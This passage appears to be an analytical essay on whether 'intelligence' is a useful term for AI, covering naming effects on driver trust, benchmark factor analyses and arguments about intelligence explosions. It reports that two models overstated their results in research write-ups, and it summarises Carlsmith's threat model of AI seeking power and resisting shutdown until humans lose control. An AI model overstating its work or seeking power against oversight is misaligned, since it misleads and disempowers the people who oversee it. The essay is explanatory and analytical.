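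The best evidence on behaviour comes from research on automated cars. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, describe a German experiment in which people read either a flattering or a cautious introduction to an automated car and then drove it in a simulator. Those who read the flattering introduction looked away from the road for longer, were slower to take over in an emergency and were more likely to crash. A whole introduction caused this over-reliance, and nobody knows whether the label "AI" alone could do the same.

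### Are people wrong, or do they just disagree?

A word that changes people's opinion of a system misleads them only if it moves them further from the facts. Suppose software judges 90% of customer calls correctly. If people who read "statistical model" guess 85% and people who read "AI" guess 70%, then "AI" is the misleading term, because it makes them underrate the software. Langer and colleagues can't say which participants were closest to the truth, because the system in their stories didn't exist.

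Researchers who study placebo effects use a system that does nothing, so anyone who expects help from it is mistaken. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) found that descriptions of such a system raised people's expectations, and that people still believed afterward that it had helped, though there was no sign that they had done better on the task. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people expected to do better with a sham AI even when its description was negative.

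People's beliefs about driver-assistance systems can also be checked against the facts, because engineers know what the systems can do. *What's In A Name?* (2018), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot and ProPILOT to drive the car by themselves. AAA's own tests showed that they couldn't. These findings don't show that the names caused the mistake, since people might have expected the same of a system called Lane Helper.

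Singer and Jenness compared two names for the same system in the same car. According to AAA, whose foundation paid for the study, half of the 90 participants were told it was called AutonoDrive and got upbeat training that stressed what it could do. The others were told it was called DriveAssist and got training that stressed its limits. Nearly everyone understood that they had to keep paying attention, but the AutonoDrive group tended to overestimate the system and was more willing to do distracting things while driving.

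The difference often remained after about 35 minutes of motorway driving, and some people became more confident about situations the system could not handle. Because the name and the training changed together, the study can't show how much the name contributed. People who had received an in-person demonstration reacted most slowly when the system unexpectedly handed back control, but this result is about training methods.

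*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers that varied only the name of the driving system. It asked what would be safe to do while using systems then on sale, without naming the manufacturers. InsideEVs reported that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist and 27% for Super Cruise. Some drivers must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, so its reputation may have influenced them as well as the word.

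The names led people to expect too much of Autopilot and too little of Super Cruise. Singer and Jenness explain that Autopilot required drivers to move the wheel occasionally to show that they were paying attention, whereas Super Cruise used a camera to check that they were watching the road. Hands-free driving was therefore much closer to the intended use of Super Cruise than of Autopilot, yet Super Cruise was the system that the fewest people thought allowed it.

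Experience corrects some of these errors. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which 51 people each read an accurate, overoptimistic or overly pessimistic account of a cruise control system. Their beliefs became more accurate over three simulated drives in six weeks, and those who had read the overoptimistic account trusted the system least by the end. But a follow-up with 15 drivers on real roads found that people gradually forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered. People who use a chatbot every day may likewise learn how well it writes letters but not how often it is wrong about subjects they can't check.

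## Do AI capabilities go together enough to need a general term?

The dispute over the word "intelligence" depends partly on an empirical question, which is whether AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If they do, a list of separate capabilities leaves out an important fact. But a general term hides real differences if models are often good at one thing and poor at another. Researchers have plenty of test scores to help answer the question.

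Capabilities can go together in two senses. Models might rank in roughly the same order on different tests, so that the best at mathematics is also the best at law. Or a single model might be about as good at law as at mathematics, compared with people. Factor analysis deals only with the ranking, so it won't reveal a weakness that all AI models share equally.

### One factor, three or eight

Researchers who look for factors in AI treat each model like a person taking a set of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models this way and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and reported a general factor. Gignac and one of Burnell's co-authors, Andrew Conway, had already taken positions on human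 g. Gignac had defended a stable g against mutualism, and Conway was one of the two psychologists who developed process overlap theory.

The two results are closer than they look. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) notes that Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Correlated factors have something in common, which is how g reappears in Jensen's reply to Gould. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) also found a general component, roughly an average of all the tests, and smaller components for reasoning and programming.

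Most of the newer studies find one large factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 and kept only factors larger than random numbers would produce. Only one passed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a similar rule and also kept one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found one dominant component in a smaller set of models, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found one in cybersecurity tests.

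In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used published scores, which have many gaps because no company runs every test. When they hid some of the known scores, two dimensions predicted the hidden scores best.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance, and a narrower one |
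| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One component with 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 (23% of scores known) | Two dimensions with over 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | One component with 95% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a principal component is calculated from all the variance in the scores and a factor only from the variance the tests share. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues, cited by Zhu, used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight factors. But Zhu's strict rule can count too few, because with only 96 models, random numbers alone produce fairly large factors, and the rule would reject a real second factor of modest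 size. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) puts the effective number of dimensions in its own set of benchmarks at 4.8.

Some of the agreement between test results may be due to the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the single factor it found as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests broad enough to cover human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set. Still, tests with different names and subjects rank models similarly. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with seven categories of problems, found that models that were strong overall were strong in most categories.

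Ilić and Gignac found a general factor but did not settle on calling it intelligence. According to Krakauer, they thought the scores justified describing models in terms of achievement, because the factor looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill at unfamiliar problems. Evidence for a general factor therefore supports the need for some general term, but it doesn't establish which one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

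Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for comparing AI models. Epoch describes it as "similar to an IQ test". It combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch's *Overview* of the index.

Averaging each model's test scores would overrate models that had taken only easy tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, on one scale. Suppose model A gets 80% on an old test and model B gets 50%. Only B has taken a newer test, on which it gets 30%. The newer test is evidently harder, and A would probably get more than 30% on it. With enough overlaps like this, researchers can place every model and test on the scale, even if some models haven't taken some of the tests.

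Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

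The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and a few days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166 when Epoch first reported it and 169 by November. Epoch refits its whole statistical model as new results come in, so an AI's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

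An invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 shows what 174 means. Fable 5.2 should get about 80% on it and GPT-5 about 27%. With the same slope but a difficulty of 120, Fable 5.2 should get 99.6% and a model ten points behind it 98.8%, a difference too small to notice. This fits the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's remark in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that the model won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage lies in long or difficult tasks.

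The formula assumes that one dimension is enough, so it has no term for a model being good at mathematics but poor at programming. Epoch AI checked this assumption separately by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and programming were unrelated capabilities, the correlation between categories should have been much lower than the correlation within them.

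### What one number misses

In Epoch's principal component analysis of the data behind the index, the first component accounted for only about half the variance, and the second was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks but comparatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a colleague who saw the list of tests said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

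A similar pattern appeared in later models, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was a quirk of one dataset. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's general score with scores calculated from the software or mathematics benchmarks alone. The advantage in software had lasted across most generations. The weakness in mathematics seemed to be shrinking, and was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

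OpenAI's models, by contrast, tend to score higher on mathematics than on software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, a mathematics score of 170 and a software score of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but a higher software score, 167. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170. A higher score in mathematics than in software doesn't mean that the model is better at mathematics than at programming by any human standard.

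General scores can also conflict. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave that model 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1. Epoch had put it four points above GPT-5.6 Sol and two points above Fable 5.1 on its own index. Both organisations may have scored the models correctly, since they combine different tests in different ways. But then nobody can say which model is "the most intelligent" without first saying which tests count. The names of the indexes don't help, because Epoch calls its total "capabilities" and Artificial Analysis calls a similar sort of total "intelligence".

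Model rankings still differed between subjects after the next round of releases. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested new models on 206 tasks from eleven areas, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they called it bad at software engineering. A software company that chose a model by overall score might well get one unsuited to its work.

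### Uneven by human standards

So far the comparison has been between one model and another. The gaps look much larger beside what people find easy or hard.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been unsolved since 1991. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model also wrote out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, which took 30 hours.

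That same October, Epoch AI published a very different result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a method for training AI models that was as good as one people had recently found but neither model had seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, and they still did not fully solve the task.

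These results come from different systems, so they don't show that one model can prove a famous conjecture and fail at ordinary research. Fable 5.2 is better evidence, because it solved the black-hole problems but fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, as did the five other models Hong tested. Learning on the job may be part of the difficulty. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI seemed to struggle to improve by playing it repeatedly, though models have changed since then. Chollet uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn from experience in this way.

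A factor study could miss this kind of unevenness completely. If every model were very good at algebra and very bad at learning board games, the board-game scores would hardly vary, and the general factor among the remaining tests could still be very large. Epoch AI's index has the same limitation, because Epoch says its method reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not how hard they are for people.

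Some writers have responded by adding an adjective to the general term. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about uses of AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Jensen thought adjectives only made the word "intelligence" worse, but "jagged" is at least a warning not to infer a model's worst performance from its best. Readers still need a profile of the model's capabilities to see where it is weak.

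### Predicting a score on an untested task

The practical argument for a general term is that it lets people guess how a model will do on a task nobody has tried. For a hypothetical new software benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, Epoch's formula gives two forecasts for each model Lee compared, one from the model's general score and one from its software score.

| Model | General score | Forecast from general score | Software score | Forecast from software score |
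|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 55% | 164 | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 45% | 167 | 60% |

The profile and the general score lead to different forecasts of which model will win. If Fable 5.1 is better at software, the profile's forecast is right, and a buyer who relied on the general score would choose the wrong company.

But a software score comes from fewer tests, so it is less reliable. Epoch will calculate one from as few as two benchmarks. Suppose the gap between a model's true software ability and its general ability is typically 2 points, and a single benchmark typically misjudges a model by 4 points. Suppose also that the general score is accurate. Statisticians usually measure error by its average square:

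- A forecast from the general score ignores the gap, so its error is 2² = 4.
- A forecast from n software benchmarks has an error of 4² ÷ n, which is 8 for two benchmarks, 4 for four and 1 for sixteen.

With two software benchmarks, the general score is a better predictor than the profile, even for a software test. With four they are equally good, and with sixteen the profile is much better.

A forecaster can do better than using either score alone by starting from the general score and moving part of the way towards the software score. On these figures, the estimate should move a third of the way if the software score is based on two benchmarks, and four fifths of the way if it is based on sixteen. Fable 5.1's software score is 3 points above its general score, so the forecaster would add 1 point in the first case and 2.4 in the second. For a subject in which nobody has tested the model,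 such as contract law, the forecaster may have only the general score.

Zhu ran a test of this kind on real data, focusing on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, such as handling a bank's customers. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. An average of the eleven accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores. A profile of three factors accounted for 80.8%, which removes about a sixth of the error that the average leaves. The profile was clearly better for three of the four work benchmarks, and better on average for the eight that had nothing to do with paid work.

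The gain was small and depended on the statistical method. Zhu got it with linear methods, which fitted best, but methods based on decision trees reversed it. The test was also fairly easy, because when Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three could still be used to predict it. Hiding all four would have been more like facing a new kind of task.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos got a similar result from a much wider range of tests. Half of their predictions for hidden scores were within 4.6 percentage points of the actual scores. With results from five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict the rest of a model's published scores with a typical error of 3.9 points. This is evidence against the idea that 133 benchmarks measure 133 separate capabilities. However, two leading models may differ by less than four points, so the method is better at telling a strong model from a weak one than at choosing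 between two strong ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also say that a predictable test can still be worth running, since it may show where a model fails.

Taken together, the forecasts support using a general score alongside a few scores for specific capabilities. They give little support to using only a general score or only a long list of specific scores.

### Why the factor may not mean what g means in people

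Studies of AI models often mix old models with new ones. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will come in the same order on almost any test, so their scores on different tests will correlate. Similarly, if a school gave the same tests to all its pupils aged five to fifteen, almost every pair of scores would correlate strongly. Spelling would even correlate with shoe size, because older children spell better and have bigger feet.

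Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each model's performance with what they would expect for its release date. In Zhu's analysis, this lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of about 33 points. In Krakauer's, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A large general factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same age. The adjustment may go too far, because it also removes the improvements that makers have made to newer models. But the adjusted figure is the relevant one for somebody choosing between models released in the same month.

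Size has a similar effect. Larger models do better on many tests at once, and when Kearns removed the estimated effect of size, as Zhu describes, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Ruan and colleagues found that even the narrower components rose steadily with computing power within each family of models. A supporter of the general term could reasonably say that general ability in a machine would look like this, with a single cause improving everything, but "size" or "computing power" would then be a more exact name for that cause.

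AI models are less independent of one another than Spearman's 22 schoolboys were. Many are successive versions of the same model, and their makers use similar methods and overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer warns that scores may rise together because of shared data rather than a shared mechanism. The overlap also means that 96 models provide less evidence than 96 unrelated people would. Zhu's data included the same model at several settings for how long it works on an answer. This repetition did not create the general factor, because the first factor's share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one entry per model.

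A more basic difference from humans is that companies decide what their models should be good at. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Mutualism and process overlap theory raise a similar doubt about human g, but children, unlike models, aren't designed to do well on the previous year's tests.

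The factors that researchers extract also depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks they include, as Zhou and colleagues point out. All the studies above are about language models, which can attempt almost any question written in words. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index. If the studies had included AlphaGo, a spam filter and a program that reads X-rays, the general factor would presumably have been much weaker. Jensen limited g to differences within one species, and the systems called "artificial intelligence" don't form anything like a species. The factor studies may justify a general term for comparing general systems, but not for describing everything that companies sell as AI.

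Even among language models, the factor may be getting weaker. Krakauer compared models from different periods on the same four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but for only 64% among four released after September 2024, when companies began to build reasoning models. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. Zhu's much larger sample, which runs to July 2026, still had one dominant factor.

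### Results that would favour each side

Epoch suggests building a test of something unusual, keeping it out of the models' training data, and seeing whether models' results on it correlate with their general scores. If they did, even among models released within a few months of each other, this would be good evidence that people need a general term, because no developer would have trained for the test. If the order of the models looked random, the general score would mostly reflect what developers had chosen to work on. Epoch admits that outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure that any test is unusual.

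An experiment on training would be more direct. A developer could make two copies of a model, train one of them further on chip design, and then test both copies on chip design, contract law and medical diagnosis. If the trained copy improved at all three, a list of separate capabilities would leave out the connection between them. If it improved only at chip design, the list would describe the model better than any total score. Training on chip design might also improve physics but not law, which would support a few broad group factors like the ones psychologists find in people.

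Epoch regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further work. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training for particular industries, which would be odd if improving one ability improved them all. But they might spend this way even in the deep world, if specialised training were the cheapest way to improve the general ability.

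## Can arguments about very general AI be stated without the word?

Arguments that machines will become far more capable than any person seem to need the word "intelligence" more than test reports do. The best known comes from a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses everybody at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

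Good defines his machine as one that beats everybody at everything intellectual, so by definition it is better than any person at designing machines. This definition does not treat intelligence as a quantity. The difficulty is with the "even better machines" it designs, because a successor might be better at designing machines but no better at medicine, and Good gives no reason in this passage to expect otherwise.

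### Hanson's theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson parodies the intelligence explosion argument in *The Betterness Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. Soon this person has better hair, tells better jokes, and wins elections or raises an army, and may end up ruling the world. Hanson expects this to sound silly because "better" mostly describes what we want, and we have little reason to think that one discovery would bring all of it.

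Hanson thinks that when people talk about an intelligence explosion, "intelligence" means little more than "mental betterness." An intelligent thing has a great many useful capabilities, so making it broadly smarter means improving many of them, and there is generally no quick way to do that. He doubts that one machine could improve itself enough within days or weeks to take over the world, though he doesn't deny that machines will surpass people in many ways or that progress may speed up.

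Hanson and the people he criticises disagree about whether a single improvement could quickly raise many capabilities in one project. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that describes such a case, in which a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its AI system. People can argue about whether such innovations exist without using the word "intelligence", so the disagreement isn't merely verbal.

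Hanson allows one exception, for artificial restrictions. If a man is drugged so heavily that he can hardly think, stopping the drug will improve many of his abilities at once. Natural restrictions might work the same way. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and that its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. A modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster. A machine without these limits might gain many capabilities at once.

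Larger language models do better than smaller ones on many different kinds of tests, which counts against Hanson's claim that broad improvements are rare. But several companies spent years and enormous sums building them, so they don't much support the story of one machine making such gains in a few weeks.

### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers first sets out the explosion argument with the word in it. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

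1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise has the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each successor, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

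Chalmers then restates the argument for readers who doubt that there is any such thing as intelligence, or that anyone can compare it between people and machines. He replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that helps a system make successors with more of the same capacity, such as programming ability. (It has nothing to do with the psychologists' g.) H is any capacity we care about, such as the capacity to do science or to make weapons. The new premises, in plain words, are:

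1. People can create a system with more G than they have. From there on, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the best system that its possessor can create.
2. Among these successors, G "loosely tracks" H. For any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it.

It follows that, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

The first premise supports only the conclusion that we will get better and better programmers, so any conclusion about other abilities depends on the second. Nobody had to defend the second premise in the original argument, because "more intelligent" already suggested better science, better strategy and better weapons. Now each H needs separate evidence. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, and he calls the extent of such correlations a "substantive open question".

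According to the journalist Derek Thompson, people who expect superintelligence think that AI that can write its own code will produce a model that builds a better model, which builds a better model. This is Chalmers's first premise if "better" means better at writing code, but it includes the second as well if "better" means better at everything.

Loose tracking is a weak requirement, as an invented example shows. Suppose human experts score 100 at designing vaccines, a system that programs as well as people also scores 100, and each doubling of its programming ability adds ten points. The second premise is then true, because a system that programs well enough can reach any score. But a system that programs 100 times as well as people would score only 166, and one would have to program 1,024 times as well to score 200, which is hardly an explosion in vaccine design. If H has a ceiling, as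 the ability to predict lottery numbers does, the premise is false for that H.

Chalmers also makes the second premise easier to satisfy. G has to track H only within some type of system, and the designer can choose to build systems of that type. The programmer also doesn't need to have H if it can create something else that does. For example, the engineers who built AlphaGo could not have beaten the champions it beat. Similarly, a machine that is brilliant at programming but has little medical knowledge might build a good medical program if it could get the data and distinguish good treatment from bad.

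The correlations among existing models' test scores bear on this premise but don't settle it, because companies designed those models to do well at many things. Machines that design their own successors might optimize only for programming. There is also some evidence on the first premise. If G is the ability to improve AI training, the two models that Epoch AI tested in October 2026 on matching a human invention still had less of it than people.

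### "More intelligent" and "10% more intelligent"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. Carlsmith has a good answer, which is that houses also differ in many ways, but a mansion can still be a better place to live than a shack.

That is enough to say that one system is more intelligent than another. A proportionality thesis also requires saying by how much, and nobody can say whether the mansion is 40% or 400% better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends the idea of general intelligence but holds that any way of reducing it to a single linear quantity is arbitrary. If so, it is unclear what "10% more intelligent" means.

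Replacing "intelligence" with "programming ability" does not settle whether returns diminish, because the answer depends on how the ability is measured. Suppose four machines, each designed by the one before, can handle programming tasks that take a person 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Measured in hours, each machine is twice as good as the last, and progress is steady. Measured in doublings from one hour, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are then 100%, 50% and 33%, which looks like diminishing returns.

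Chalmers sees this problem in the original argument and says the argument should use a measure that fits our intuitive judgements of intelligence. The restated argument would have to rely on intuitions about programming instead. That is some improvement, because a person who says that hours of work are what matters can explain why.

Good needed only three sentences, but the formal restatement is much longer and requires definitions of a parameter, two kinds of tracking and self-amplification. When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the article, he began by defining the singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence.

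### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy is about AI systems that seek power over people, which could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. He begins with the general picture that building agents "much more intelligent than humans" is playing with fire, but says that very little depends on the term. Readers who dislike it can substitute "cognitive abilities like planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering, etc".

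Readers need some general idea of intelligence to know what the "etc" covers. Most would add "imagining" to the list but not "digesting".

The general picture often comes with a comparison to chimpanzees. People are more intelligent than chimpanzees and now control their fate, so people should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight", pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

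For the detailed argument he uses three properties instead:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
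- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power.

He then argues in six steps. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. Some of the systems in use will seek power on a large scale, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

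The word "intelligence" does not appear in any of the six premises, apart from the "AI" in "AI systems". People who disagree can say which premise they reject and how likely they think each one is. Carlsmith gave the first about a 65% chance and all six together about 5%, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets his premises beside its own separate claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test whether a model knows these things much more easily than whether it is "more intelligent than us".

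A system can also have some of the three properties without the others, a difference that a ranking by intelligence would hide. AlphaGo makes plans, but its model of the world covers only a Go board. A language model might write an excellent business plan on request, but this counts as agentic planning only if the model uses the plan to choose actions that promote its own objectives.

The argument also does not require very general AI. A system that is good at hacking and copying itself could spread widely, and one that is good only at science could design a new virus. Carlsmith says this is partly why he did not use "AGI" or "superintelligence". A company that calls its system "narrow" to reassure the public therefore does not answer his argument unless it also says what the system is good at.

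Carlsmith reintroduces generality as a forecast about what developers will build. The best torches and cameras are better than the ones in a phone, but people carry the phone because having everything in one device is convenient. A business may prefer one assistant to separate programs for email, scheduling and travel for the same reason. He also thinks the cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to build systems that can learn almost any new task efficiently.

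This argument loses little without the word "intelligence", but it depends heavily on other mental words. Carlsmith thinks unclear concepts like planning and objectives are among the most likely ways for arguments of this kind to mislead. To limit that risk, he requires only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one. He also considers talking directly about systems that cause catastrophes, without mentioning objectives, but then it is hard to say why anyone should expect a catastrophe. His main reason is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that pursues one will tend to seek more money or computing power and resist being switched off. He could not give that reason without the word "objective" or something close to it.

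### Automated research and AI services

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Applying this definition doesn't require judging how intelligent a machine is. Carlsmith objects that such a transformation is what people are trying to forecast, so it can't also be the cause.

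Karnofsky later named a cause, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. It warns that new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies might arrive in quick succession. Although the paper's title includes the word "intelligence", its claim can be stated without it.

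Research is a good choice for Chalmers's G because it is also a large part of H. Better research produces better AI, and it also directly produces vaccines and weapons, so the argument relies less on a correlation between unlike capacities. It still relies on one to some extent, because "research" covers both proving theorems and growing cells, and a system might be superb at the first but little help with the second. An account based on research can also miss dangers that have little to do with it, such as a system gaining a lot of power by winning people's trust.

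Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different change in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He says that earlier writers typically pictured a superintelligent system as the mind of a rational agent. In the abstract, he suggests asking instead how developers produce AI systems, what the systems do and what they will make possible. Broadly, they perform tasks to provide services, which include translation and AI development itself. AI development could therefore speed up as its services improved one another, without any single machine becoming enormously intelligent.

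Drexler kept the word "intelligence". His subtitle describes comprehensive AI services "as General Intelligence", and his later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. He applied the word to a collection of machines instead of a single machine, which makes it easier to ask practical questions about each service, such as who ordered it and who checks the results.

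But looking at the services one at a time can hide what they do together. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's planning. One program predicts how much a plan would earn, a second writes plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other programs. The combination is directed at raising the company's earnings, though no single program is. Developers also now rely on large general models that they adapt to many jobs, so a list of twenty services might describe a single model.

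### From intelligence to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that dropping the word helps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they say the real issue is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

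Narayanan and Kapoor write, "Once we stop using the terms 'intelligence' and 'superintelligence', things become much clearer." Without those terms, the worry has two steps. Growing capabilities may give AI systems more and more power, and that power may lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to act on the first step by limiting what systems can access and by monitoring and auditing them. They say people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and concentrate on the second, trying to ensure that very powerful systems don't act against human interests.

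Stating the arguments without the word "intelligence" makes the dispute clearer. The two camps disagree about whether people can keep very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, which is easier to investigate than whether superintelligence is possible.

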